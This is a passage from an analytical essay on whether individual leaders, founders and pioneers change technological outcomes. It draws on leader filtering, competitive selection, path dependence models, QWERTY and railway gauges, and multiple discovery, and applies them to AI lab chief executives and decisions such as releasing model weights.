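| Everyone | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Within 0.5 of the mean | 38% | 0 | 0.28 |
| Anyone below the mean | 50% | −0.80 | 0.60 |
| At least 1 below the mean | 16% | −1.53 | 0.45 |

A one-sided filter leaves candidates less alike than the board's filter does, but it also shifts their average. If investors reject everyone more cautious than the mean, the finalists still differ noticeably, but all are less willing to delay than the average member of the original field. The choice among finalists then matters less than the investors' choice of filter. Berry and Fowler's warning that a randomly chosen leader could still change results a great deal is especially relevant here.

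A tight filter also means that a leader who bypassed it is less likely to be replaced by someone similar. Suppose a candidate with a score of 1.5 becomes chief executive without passing the board's filter, perhaps because the predecessor died suddenly. The next chief executive will probably come from the accepted group and score at most 0.5, so the two would differ by at least 1.

But boards seldom directly measure a candidate's willingness to delay a product. They look at sales records, references and temperament. If the trait they screen has a correlation of 0.5 with willingness to delay, the same filter reduces the standard deviation of willingness only from 1 to 0.88. Even with a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation would be 0.51, almost twice as large as under direct screening. A thorough search can therefore produce finalists who look interchangeable but disagree about AI risk,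 if nobody asked them about it.

### The test on American presidents

Mukunda's two main hypotheses in *Enter the Presidents*, a chapter of *Indispensable*, are that unfiltered leaders tend to have a high impact and that their performance varies more than that of filtered leaders. The United States is a good place to test these hypotheses because it chooses so many outsiders. He told Boise State Public Radio (2012) that he had coded 19 of 40 presidents as unfiltered, compared with at most three British prime ministers since 1832.

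According to Whitford and Elkind, Mukunda drew up a consensus ranking of the presidents' performance. He then classified each president as filtered or unfiltered, with eight years of national political experience in elective office as the dividing line. Seven of the ten highest-ranked presidents were unfiltered: Lincoln, both Roosevelts, Washington, Wilson, Eisenhower and Polk. Eight of the ten lowest-ranked were also unfiltered: Harding, Pierce, Andrew Johnson, George W. Bush, Grant, Fillmore, Tyler and Coolidge.

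That leaves only four unfiltered presidents among the 20 in the middle. If filtration had nothing to do with the rankings, 15 or more of the 19 unfiltered presidents would land at the two ends by chance only about six times in 10,000. On these figures, support for the second hypothesis looks very strong.

The result depends heavily on how presidents are coded as filtered or unfiltered. Five of the 15 unfiltered presidents at the extremes, Polk, Johnson, Tyler, Pierce and Fillmore, had spent at least eight years in Congress, long enough to count as filtered on years alone. Polk had served in the House for 14 years and had been its Speaker. All five reached the presidency by an unusual route. Tyler, Fillmore and Johnson were vice-presidents whose president died, and Polk and Pierce were surprise nominees of deadlocked party conventions. One can reasonably say that they bypassed the normal filter,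 but that takes a judgement beyond counting years, and whoever makes it already knows how their presidencies turned out.

If all five counted as filtered and nobody in the middle group changed category, ten of the 20 presidents at the extremes would be unfiltered, compared with four of the 20 in the middle. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 5% of the time. The difference would still be in the direction Mukunda predicted, but the evidence for it would be much weaker, because reclassifying even a few presidents makes a large difference when there are only 40.

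Whitford and Elkind noted that some readers might question the consensus in historians' rankings, but even a unanimous ranking would measure how well a presidency went, not how much the president differed from the likely successor. A war or depression could also produce the pattern by itself, if voters turn to outsiders in bad times and historians judge presidencies in bad times to be triumphs or disasters. Lincoln governed during a civil war, and any president in those years would probably have ranked near the top or the bottom.

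Mukunda's case studies deal with this better because they name the alternatives. The obvious Republican candidate in 1860 was William Seward, an experienced senator, while Lincoln was a former one-term congressman. The Boise State Public Radio report included the argument that there might not have been a war if Seward had been president. Thomas Jefferson was filtered, and Mukunda concluded that other presidents would have handled the Louisiana Purchase much as he did. Whitford and Elkind were unconvinced that Jefferson's role was as small as Mukunda claimed, and suggested that Mukunda was himself an unfiltered historian.

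His cases outside politics are weaker evidence. He examined eight leaders from dictatorships, the armed forces, business and science who were widely believed to have had a large effect, and classed all eight as unfiltered. To learn whether avoiding the filter matters, he would also have needed to examine some unfiltered leaders who had no effect and some filtered leaders who had a large one.

What counts as a filter is also less clear outside politics. *Beyond Politics*, another chapter of *Indispensable*, covers Judah Folkman, whose work changed the understanding of cancer. Folkman became chief of surgery at Boston Children's Hospital at 34. Mukunda classes him as unfiltered, even though surgeons had evaluated him closely. That seems right only if the relevant filter was the one for cancer researchers.

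### Luck among near-identical candidates

If screening makes candidates similar, it should be hard to predict which of them will do well. In *Almost Random Careers* (1977), James C. March and James G. March studied the careers of Wisconsin school superintendents between 1940 and 1972. They argued that the people who reach such posts have already passed so many tests that their remaining differences explain little about where they go next.

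This is an example of what *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* calls a chance explanation. Such an explanation assumes everyone starts out identical and shows how random variation can still produce very different careers. One such process is the "false record effect", which the blog Farnam Street describes from a 1978 paper by the same two researchers. Managers of identical ability will have very different records for a while because some are luckier, as did the equally good coaches in Berry and Fowler's simulated leagues.

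Adding up results over time makes such differences last longer. Suppose two equally able executives run similar divisions, and their employer compares their cumulative results at the end of each year. There is a 35% chance that the same executive will be ahead every year for ten years. If that happened, observers would find it hard to believe that the two were interchangeable.

However, people whose careers look random could still act differently in the job. If superintendents disagree about how to teach reading, but school districts don't consider this when hiring, careers could look random even though the choice of superintendent matters to the pupils. March and March's argument is therefore better evidence that candidates are similar in whatever employers reward than that they are similar in everything.

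It also shows a limit to Mukunda's theory. Filtration works only if evaluators learn something about the candidates, and short records largely reflect luck. A company that has grown from a few dozen people to several thousand in five years may promote executives on records too short to tell them apart, in which case its promotion system will not have made them much alike.

### When competition does the selecting

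Even if every leader were unique, competition might still push organisations in the same direction. The term "technological determinist", used mostly by critics, describes someone who believes that societies can do little to alter the path along which technology develops. In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a limited version of this idea, which he called *military-economic adaptationism*. He argued that economic and military competition constrains how societies and their technologies develop together.

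Selection starts when some groups adopt a technology that makes them richer or better armed and others don't. Groups without it lose customers, territory or influence, or they see the danger and copy their competitors. Eventually, most of the remaining groups use the technology, whatever their leaders originally wanted.

A small advantage takes a long time to have this effect. Suppose companies that adopt a technology and companies that refuse it start with equal total sales. If the ratio of the adopters' sales to the others' rises by 5% a year, the adopters would have 56% of the market after five years, 73% after 20 and 92% after 50. A chief executive who refuses the technology could keep her company going for her whole career. If the ratio rose by 50% a year, the adopters would have 88% after five years, and she would probably have to adopt the technology or leave her job.

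This is why Dafoe treats scale as the most important condition in determining where a theory applies. A single company or country may have considerable freedom for a few years, while the world as a whole has much less over several decades. Historians who study one laboratory can therefore be right that its members could have chosen differently, even if determinists are right that the choice made little difference to the technology's eventual spread.

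The mechanism also works only if competitors can punish a refusal. In the seventeenth century, Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted gunmaking and most foreign trade, and for about two hundred years no outside power punished them for it. American warships arrived in 1853, and within a few decades a new government was building a modern army and navy. Individual rulers could keep the technology out for generations, but only while the country was isolated. An agreement binding all competitors would give them similar freedom to refuse.

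States rarely disappear, so much of this pressure has to work through fear of losing rather than actual defeat. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition among states makes leaders more willing to enact policies that speed up the adoption of technology, because they want to avoid attack or coercion by other countries. That supports Dafoe's mechanism, but individuals can still matter because two leaders may judge the danger of falling behind differently.

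Military planners already reason about AI this way. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* warns that American procurement cannot match the speed at which China and Russia adapt, and that the United States may have to reform during a war if it doesn't do so now. The warning is evidence that officials feel competitive pressure, but also that an institution can be under such pressure for years without adapting.

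It is also unclear what competition will favour. According to *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), most of AI's impressive applications have come from the commercial world, and war is very different from commerce. The economic conditions that make AI worthwhile for companies may be missing on a battlefield. If so, an army might lose nothing by declining to copy a commercial success, and might waste money by copying it. If a technology's usefulness depends on the institution using it, competition does not select for it everywhere.

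### The constructivist reply

Scholars who call themselves constructivists hold that people and institutions shape technology at least as much as it shapes them. One of their objections is that believing an outcome is inevitable can bring it about. Dotson (2015) is interested in the social processes that lead people to see certain technologies as obligatory or unavoidable, and emphasises that belief's antidemocratic slant. If every executive assumes that someone else will build a dangerous system, each has a reason to build it first. An observer of the resulting race might conclude that competition had left nobody a choice, although some of the pressure came from the executives' expectations of one another.

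This is a good reason to distrust executives who say they had no choice. But it does not refute Dafoe's mechanism, because a competitor's lead can be real whether or not anyone believes in inevitability. Dafoe counts constructivist theories as special cases of a broader account in which many kinds of selection act on technology, including military and economic competition. Voters, courts and professional bodies can also select, and they may favour something other than wealth or power.

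A more awkward problem is telling selection apart from luck. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* describes models in which every company draws its growth rate from the same distribution. No strategy is better than any other in these models, yet a few giants still emerge. Suppose many identical companies are each equally likely to grow or shrink by 50% every year. After ten years, about one in a thousand will have grown every time, and it will be roughly 240 times as large as the typical company. If that company happened to release products quickly, people would probably conclude that the market rewards speed. So even if today's largest AI companies all move fast, that is weak evidence that a slower one could not have survived.

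### Founders and the filters around them

Five of the seven company leaders in Pillay's account (Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg) founded or co-founded their companies. The other two, Pichai and Nadella, rose through firms that others had built. By Mukunda's reasoning, the five founders are lightly filtered, because no board compared them with similar insiders before they took charge. His theory predicts that they will vary more than ordinary chief executives and be more likely to make both very good and very bad decisions.

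But founders of AI labs selected themselves. Anyone who thought that nobody should build highly capable AI was unlikely to start a company to build it. This self-selection resembles the one-sided filter in the bottom row of the table, which accepts only 16% of the field. The people who pass are far from average in one direction and more alike than a random group. The argument fits Zuckerberg less well, because he founded a social network long before his company's AI models became important.

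Self-selection probably makes founders more alike in whether they want to build powerful AI than in how they want to build it. People can want to build it and still fear it greatly, as Musk's 20% estimate of the chance of annihilation shows. Two founders may both be determined to train the next model but disagree about how long to test it or which customers to refuse. So a different set of founders would probably also have chosen to build powerful AI, and the case for individual influence is stronger for decisions about how to build it.

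Other people then limit what founders can do with their unusual views. Investors can decline to fund a company that delays too long, researchers can leave for a competitor, and customers can buy elsewhere. These pressures affect decisions rather than who holds the job, and their strength depends partly on who controls the votes. A founder who needs billions of dollars for the next round of training may face several such checks every year, even if nobody screened them for the job.

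Founders also help filter their successors. They hire the deputies from whom a board would probably choose, and they are likely to prefer people who share their outlook. A founder who was hard to replace in a company's first year could therefore be easier to replace by its tenth, because the deputies would carry on in the same way. If the board instead hired a conventional executive from a large company, the theory predicts that the company would move towards ordinary industry practice.

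### How to tell whether selection is at work

Evidence for filtration would have to come from before the appointment. Researchers could collect what each finalist had said or done about releases, safety tests and military customers, and compare the finalists with the wider field of people who might have wanted the job. If the finalists differed much less from one another on these questions than people in the wider field did, screening would be making successors alike. If they differed just as much, the board would be selecting for other traits. Researchers would also need to define "unfiltered" before looking at results, to avoid the problem with Polk and Johnson.

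Comparing companies would also help test whether selection makes successors alike. If it does, founder-led labs should differ from one another more than labs with promoted chief executives do, and a lab's policies should move towards the industry average when a filtered successor replaces its founder. There are so few frontier labs that even a clear difference could be due to chance. Researchers might learn more by treating each decision as a data point, though decisions by the same person are not independent evidence.

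If Dafoe's mechanism applies to competition between organisations, a company that turns down something useful will lose money, staff or customers, or reverse its decision, and this will happen faster where competitors are stronger. One part of testing this is checking whether another company takes the refused business. If several labs kept very different policies for many years and the more cautious ones didn't shrink, that would be evidence against strong selection at the level of companies. It would be much weaker evidence if investors had been subsidising all of them, because competition would not yet have hurt any of them.

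## When does one person's choice have lasting effects?

Whether one person's choice lasts depends largely on whether later events reinforce it or cancel it. Competitors and later leaders undo many unusual decisions, but some become harder to reverse over time. Companies still lay railway track to a width that the engineer George Stephenson carried over from horse-drawn coal carts in the 1820s. His choice lasted because each railway that used his width gave the next one a reason to use it too, an effect called path dependence.

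### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of path dependence is the Pólya urn. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The more often red comes up, the more likely it is to come up again. The share of red balls eventually settles at a random value. As Pemantle explains in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely from this starting point, so two urns that start out identical may end up 90% red and 20% red.

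To measure individual influence, suppose that someone picks the colour of one draw instead of leaving it to chance. *A martingale approach for Pólya urn processes* (2020) shows that the expected share of red after any ordinary draw equals the share before it. The expected long-run share is therefore the share just after the chosen draw. If the urn holds N balls and R of them are red, choosing red makes that share (R + 1) ÷ (N + 1), and choosing blue makes it R ÷ (N + 1). The gap between the two is:

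**difference in expected long-run share = 1 ÷ (N + 1)**

At the first draw, the urn holds two balls and the gap is a third. Once it holds 102 balls, the gap is about 1%. These figures assume that the likely successor would have picked the opposite colour. If the successor would have left the first draw to chance, choosing red raises the expected share of red only from a half to two thirds, so the gap is a sixth.

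Even the person who picks the first colour doesn't control the result. After a first red draw, red ends up with the majority 75% of the time. Early draws also matter less when the urn starts with more balls. If it starts with 100 of each colour, the long-run share of red has a 95% chance of being between 43% and 57%, whatever order the early draws come in.

Many processes instead return to a trend. If a disturbance shrinks by a fifth each period, about 11% of it remains after ten periods and about 1% after 20. If each ball drawn from an urn is put back with two more of its own colour and one of the other, the share of red balls also always drifts back towards a half. *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* contrasts such urns, named after Bernard Friedman, with Pólya's, and notes that economists have used both kinds to model how industries grow.

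Reinforcement can also be stronger than in Pólya's urn. Suppose the urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. After a first red draw, the chance of red next time is 4/5 instead of 2/3, and there is a 54% chance that blue is never drawn. *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) gives the general condition under which one colour eventually takes every draw. In a process like this, a leader's early choice could settle the outcome within a few steps.

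### Where self-reinforcement comes from

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur imagines an island where everyone gets a car at about the same time and nobody prefers the left or the right side of the road. At first people drive on both. Once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers choose it too, and the island stays with that side even if the other would have been better. Small rewards for individual drivers to switch would probably not change this.

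Puffert's survey *Path Dependence* describes several ways technologies can reinforce themselves. Makers improve a product, or make it more cheaply, as they gain experience. Some products become more useful as more people use them. An owner who replaces one part of a system must match the rest, and people seldom replace everything at once because equipment and skills last for years. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) adds that expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely. But wider use can also make a technology less attractive. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as builders use up the best sites for dams. In such cases, early accidents tend to average out.

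A simple version of Arthur's model shows how much one buyer can matter. Half the buyers get a payoff of 10 from technology A and 8 from technology B when both are new, and the other half get the reverse. Each technology's payoff rises by 1 for every ten people who have adopted it. Buyers arrive in random order and follow their own preferences until one technology leads by more than 20 adopters, after which everyone chooses the leader.

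With these payoffs, about 440 people choose on average before the market locks in. When the technologies are level, a buyer who picks A instead of B raises A's chance of winning from 48% to 52%. Someone who controls ten purchases and uses them all on A raises it from 50% to 74%. Unlike in the urn, choosing early doesn't in itself give a buyer more influence. The 300th buyer has as much influence as the first if the technologies are still level, but a single buyer who arrives long after lock-in has none.

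Arthur treated the order in which buyers arrive as a "historical small event", which he defined as something outside the observer's knowledge. Such an event need not be inherently random. A chief executive's choice will look like an accident to an analyst whose model leaves out her beliefs, though someone who knew her well might have predicted it.

### Railway tracks and keyboards

Stephenson's choice of track width is an unusually good example of an individual decision with lasting effects because historians know what his rivals planned. He had worked on a mining tramway near Newcastle with rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart, and he kept that width for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for engineers elsewhere. The rival team for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert concludes that if they had won, track widths worldwide would have developed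 differently, perhaps very differently. More than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's width, although engineers have usually favoured a wider one.

Stephenson's choice of track width passes the test for lasting individual influence better than most. His likely replacement would have chosen a different width, and switching widths later has been expensive. Spain, which uses a different width from France, has faced an estimated bill of $5 billion to convert. But Stephenson affected the form railways took, and there is no reason to think Britain would have gone without them if he had lost the contract. He chose the width by continuing his earlier practice rather than through any special insight, which fits Hook's idea that someone can change events without exceptional qualities.

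The best-known example, the QWERTY keyboard, is more controversial. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY became the standard through an early accident. Typing schools first taught touch-typing on QWERTY machines, offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners then chose the layout that offices had. David thought this kept people on QWERTY even after August Dvorak designed a better layout in the 1930s.

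*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found almost no evidence that Dvorak's layout was better. It showed that David had relied on dubious experiments, and it cited ergonomic studies that put the layout's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. The usability expert Donald Norman has estimated the advantage at about 10%. Puffert accepts that retraining typists would cost more than it gained, but he points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never refuted David's account of how QWERTY won. They argued that manufacturers could have taught typing on other layouts, but did not show that any had done so when it mattered.

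What the critics accept matters more for replaceability than what they deny. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguished three degrees of path dependence:

- **First-degree:** an early choice persists but does no harm.
- **Second-degree:** the choice persists and turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when making it.
- **Third-degree:** people end up with the worse option even though they knew of a better one and had a workable way to get it.

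They called the first two commonplace and disputed only the third, because only avoidable mistakes would show that markets fail. But an individual can have lasting influence without a market failure. Stephenson's choice could shape railways for two centuries even if every company that copied him acted sensibly.

Later work suggests that QWERTY's early success owed less to luck than David thought. In early typewriters, neighbouring typebars (the metal arms that print the letters) tended to jam if a typist struck them in quick succession. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, counted how often three layouts would have caused this risk on an 1896 Remington if someone had typed out Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*:

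| Layout | Risky letter pairs in the novel | Average gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | 158 | 860 words |
| Dvorak | 5,099 | 27 words |
| Alphabetical | 9,649 | 14 words |

QWERTY was an excellent solution to typewriter jams, a problem modern keyboards don't have. Its history is therefore good evidence that a choice can outlast the reason for it, but weak evidence that accidents decide which technology wins. Another inventor facing the same jams would have had to avoid the same jam-prone letter pairs, but might have done so with a different layout.

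Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that owners of a better technology can profit by helping it overcome a bad start. In another of Arthur's examples, the first adopter would get 10 from technology A or 4 from technology B, but every ten adoptions of a technology raise its payoff, by 1 for A and by 3 for B. If each buyer considers only the current payoffs, everyone picks A. After 90 adoptions, A's payoff is 19, whereas B's would have been 31 after as many. A supplier of B could prevent this by subsidising the first 20 buyers, at a total cost of 63 in the same units, after which buyers would choose B without help.

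The subsidy would then be indispensable, but the particular supplier might not be, since any profit-seeking owner who saw the same figures would pay it. Personal judgement matters more when nobody can see the figures. Puffert thinks imperfect foresight is common, especially with unproven products in new markets. One example is the contest between two video recorder formats, Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS. Sony chose a more compact cassette, while JVC chose a longer playing time and shared its format with several large competitors. These decisions helped VHS gain an early lead, which grew as other companies came to expect it to win.

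### Periods when choices count for more

One person's influence over an arrangement can grow again long after it begins. British railways kept using small, inefficient coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. The economic historian Peter Scott estimated that modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But mines and other owners held many of the wagons, and the railways would have saved little until most had been replaced. The wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both the railways and the mines, about a century after the arrangement began. A politician could therefore make a change within a few years that railway managers had been unable to make for decades.

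Political scientists call such periods *critical junctures*. Giovanni Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen (2007) defined them as relatively short periods in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. Institutions and routines limit leaders less than they normally do, and the choices leaders make are hard to reverse later. A juncture is short relative to how long its effects last, so a two-year juncture may be brief if its consequences last for 40. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics*, likewise described political development as punctuated by moments that shape what follows, because some courses are almost impossible to reverse.

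Being in charge at the right moment can matter more than being in charge for a long time. In a hypothetical example, a minister has a 2% chance of permanently changing a policy in an ordinary year and a 30% chance in a critical one. A minister who serves for 15 ordinary years has a 26% chance of changing it, slightly less than the 30% chance of one who serves only for the critical year.

Historians risk calling any period before a large change a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen's definition avoids this because it depends on which choices were available, not on whether things changed. A period in which leaders narrowly reject a radical reform still counts. Capoccia and Kelemen also insist on specifying what a juncture is critical for. A boardroom crisis may be a critical juncture for a company but not for its industry.

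### Two experiments that replayed history

Historians see only one version of events, but researchers can sometimes run the same process several times. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) did this with music. They recruited 14,341 people online and let them listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds had the same songs and started with no downloads.

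The popular songs became more popular when people could see the download counts, and different songs came first in different worlds. Both effects were stronger when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity. One song that ranked 26th among people who could not see the counts came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs, as measured by those independent choices, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could rank almost anywhere.

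In a follow-up published in 2008, Salganik and Watts reversed the counts, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real as new participants followed it, but the very best songs gradually recovered. The effects of this one intervention therefore lasted, but they were weakest where quality differed most. The participants were choosing free songs for a few minutes, and no record company was trying to restore its songs' popularity, so the results probably overstate how long the effects of a similar intervention would last in a competitive industry.

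The biologist Richard Lenski began a much longer experiment in 1988. He founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from nearly identical ancestors and put each in its own flask with the same limited supply of glucose. Every day, his team moved 1% of each population to a fresh flask. They froze samples every 500 generations so that they could restart evolution from earlier points.

The twelve populations changed in many of the same ways. After 20,000 generations, they grew roughly 70% faster than their ancestors on average, and their cells had become larger. All twelve also lost the ability to feed on a sugar called ribose. But after about 31,500 generations, only one population had begun to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start and that *E. coli* normally cannot use when oxygen is present.

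Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski (2008) then used the frozen samples to find out whether this was a rare accident that could have happened at any time. None of the trillions of cells they tested from the ancestor and the first 15,000 generations evolved the ability, but cells from later samples of the same population sometimes did. An earlier mutation had apparently made the change much more likely, so the outcome depended on what had already happened in that flask.

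Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues (2016) challenged the idea that the change is inherently rare. They put *E. coli* in conditions that strongly rewarded feeding on citrate, and the ability evolved dozens of times, in as few as 12 generations. The two results are compatible, because a change may depend on a particular history when its reward is weak or indirect but arise from many histories when the reward is strong.

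### Were many paths open?

We have no frozen samples from which to rerun the history of technology, but comparing separate societies is a rough substitute. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected cases in which societies took surprisingly different technological paths. In *No True Scotland* he mentions the stick charts that Pacific Island navigators used, and Cahokia, a complex and hierarchical society in North America that had no writing. Farmers in Neolithic Britain built Silbury Hill, a mound comparable in age and volume to the pyramids of Giza. Maas infers that more branches of technology were viable than we would naively assume, and he argues that being premodern is no reason to dismiss these cases.

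The opposing view is that modern economies leave much less room for such variety. Maas quotes the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who thought that an "economic force field" guides technology under capitalism. He concluded that we can say much more about the path of technology in the nineteenth-century United States than in ancient China or Rome. Dafoe's account of competitive selection likewise implies that strong incentives make paths converge.

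Maas replies that historians disagree about what made the industrial revolution possible. Which earlier choices were essential depends on whether the main cause was coal, population, printing, a culture of improvement or luck. He also cites the historian Peter Perdue's argument that premodern farming societies were hardly static. Maas adds that the effects of a single invention may be easier to study where change was slower, because they become clear before the next invention arrives.

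These are good reasons to keep premodern cases in the evidence, but they don't show that modern incentives are weak. Many of Maas's societies had little contact with one another, whereas AI companies can read one another's papers and hire one another's staff. Differences between societies also don't by themselves show that individuals caused them. A society may take an unusual path because of its religion, laws or geography, and might have done so whoever was in charge. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, says that historians who look closely at the origins of technologies generally see them as social products.

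### Early choices in AI

Page (2006) observed in *Path Dependence* that people had come to use the term for almost any process in which someone claims to find increasing returns. So for each early choice in AI that is said to have lasting effects, it is worth asking what would make it persist and who could still reverse it.

Chips and software may be one reason a choice has lasting effects. The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) calls it a *hardware lottery* when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks, the kind of system behind today's leading AI models, struggled for decades partly because ordinary processors ran them slowly. They did much better on graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games. Engineers then designed chips and software specifically for neural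 networks, and the decision to scale up language models, among others, later benefited from that work. An idea that needs different hardware now has to compete against decades of improvements to existing chips and software.

Nuclear power may be a similar case. The economist Robin Cowan argued that the light-water reactor became dominant because governments adapted it from submarine reactors and rushed it into use during the Cold War. Engineers' growing experience with it then made it the sensible choice for new plants, even though other designs might have been better with equal development.

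The hardware lottery is better evidence that AI could have developed differently than that any one person chose its path. Millions of people bought graphics chips to play games, not to help neural networks. An individual could matter more now by funding an alternative until it catches up, as the supplier of technology B did in Arthur's example. Maas stressed how uncertain he was, but he thought that specialised hardware raises the cost of new research directions mainly for academics and probably less for private labs. If he is right, the heads of a few rich companies are freer than most researchers to pursue new directions.

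Releasing a model's weights has lasting effects because nobody can recall them. A company that keeps its weights private and sells access can change the model, shut it down or refuse a customer. Once others have downloaded the weights, the company can only stop distributing new copies. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of LLaMA, its language model. About a week later, someone posted them on a public forum, and Meta could not get them back.

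A chief executive who releases a model's weights makes that choice for every successor, while a decision to keep them private lasts only as long as later leaders agree. Suppose five people run a company in turn, and each has a 20% chance of releasing a certain model if it is still private. There is a 67% chance that one of them releases it, even though each would probably have kept it private.

But an irreversible decision may not matter much. Even if copies of a released model last indefinitely, they make a difference only until another company releases something as good. If that takes three months, the lasting effect may be small. It could still be large if people do something irreversible in those months, or if developers build so many tools around the first model that they keep using its successors.

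Early safety standards could persist the way railway track widths have. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) calls early technical and governance choices that leave lasting traces in later models "foundational imprints." His examples include training data, the rules for whose instructions a model follows first, and the safety frameworks that leading labs publish. He offers a mechanism and some illustrations but doesn't measure how long any imprint lasts.

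How long a standard lasts probably depends on what other people build on it. If testing companies design their equipment around one lab's definition of a dangerous capability, and regulators then write that definition into law, changing it means changing the equipment and the law at the same time. The person who first drafted the definition may then have had as much lasting influence as Stephenson. If nothing outside the company depends on a safety framework, the next chief executive can rewrite it.

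## Would AI have developed the same way without its pioneers?

George Stephenson's track width spread around the world, and a rival engineer would have chosen a different one. Scientific ideas may leave less room for individual influence, because two people who study the same problem with the same tools can reach the same answer. If the main ideas behind AI were like that, losing any one pioneer would have changed who published an idea and perhaps when, but little else.

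### How often do several people make the same discovery?

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and doesn't depend on a single inventor. Kelly (2010) quotes one of their examples, in which at least six men claimed to have independently applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked whether the electric railway wasn't inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

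Merton (1963) argued in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers turn to the problem. He had earlier suggested that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, even those that only one person seems to have made. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts one of his examples, Henry Cavendish, who left many of his results unpublished. Later scientists rediscovered them without having seen his work.

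A long list of such cases shows that independent discovery is possible, but not how common it is. Brian Potter tried to measure this in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, using a Wikipedia list of about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them (55%), he found that more than one person had described a plausible design, made a serious attempt or succeeded. For 72 (38%), more than one had succeeded or come close.

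The gap between the two figures shows how much the count depends on what qualifies as the same invention. Julius Lilienfeld patented something like a transistor in 1926, two decades before Bell Labs built one, but he almost certainly could not have made it work with the materials of his day. Independence is also hard to establish. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, but Hancock apparently started after examining a sample of Goodyear's. Lemley wrote in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost all significant technologies are invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time, but the share is well below that even under Potter's loosest definition.

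Lists of inventions also leave out everything that nobody invented. Suppose that each possible invention has a random number of successful independent inventors, with an average of *m* (a Poisson distribution). Among the inventions that somebody did make, the share with more than one inventor is:

**share with several inventors = 1 − m ÷ (eᵐ − 1)**

An average of 0.89 gives Potter's 38%, but it also leaves 41% of the possible inventions with no successful inventor. A high rate of multiple invention is therefore compatible with many good ideas never being realized. The model is crude, since some inventions are much easier than others. It also ignores people who were close to succeeding but gave up when they heard that someone else had got there first. Multiple invention would look more common if they had continued.

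For ordinary research, the rates are far lower. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several attempts to measure them. In structural biology, where nearly all teams submit their results to a shared database, more than one team had worked independently on 2.9% of proteins. A 1966 survey of academics implies that competitors beat researchers to about 2.5% of their projects. Clancy then asks how long an idea would have to wait for someone else if its discoverer gave up:

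**chance that nobody finds it within t years = (1 − annual chance of discovery)ᵗ**

If an idea has a 2% to 3% chance of being found each year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody finds it within 20 years. If the annual chance is 10%, which may be more realistic for an idea that researchers can see is important, the chance that nobody finds it falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that someone else would probably make science's central discoveries, but that the more peripheral ones are less secure. He thinks the ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter is less worried because his list includes inventions of this kind and still has many that more than one person made independently, though he calls that weak evidence.

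The Cold War provides a rough check, because it kept American and Soviet mathematicians partly isolated. After it ended, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis got help from a Soviet colleague with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. Nobody he had asked in America could solve it, but Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. However, the total number of papers and citations in mathematics changed little once ideas could move freely, so the most important results may already have crossed the border or been discovered on both sides.

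### What happens to a field when a leading scientist dies?

Deaths allow a more direct test, as they do for national leaders. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly, at an average age of 57. It covered 5,267 pairings of these stars with surviving co-authors, and compared the co-authors with similar scientists whose star collaborators were still alive. After a star died, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover.

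The fall was steeper for co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's. It was no steeper when the star had good connections to the main US funder of medical research, so the co-authors seem to have lost a source of ideas rather than help with getting funding. *Cognitive Distance, Spillovers, and Complementarity* (Si and Wang, 2026) also studied the unexpected deaths of eminent life scientists, and found that high-quality output fell significantly only among collaborators who were intellectually close to the scientist who died.

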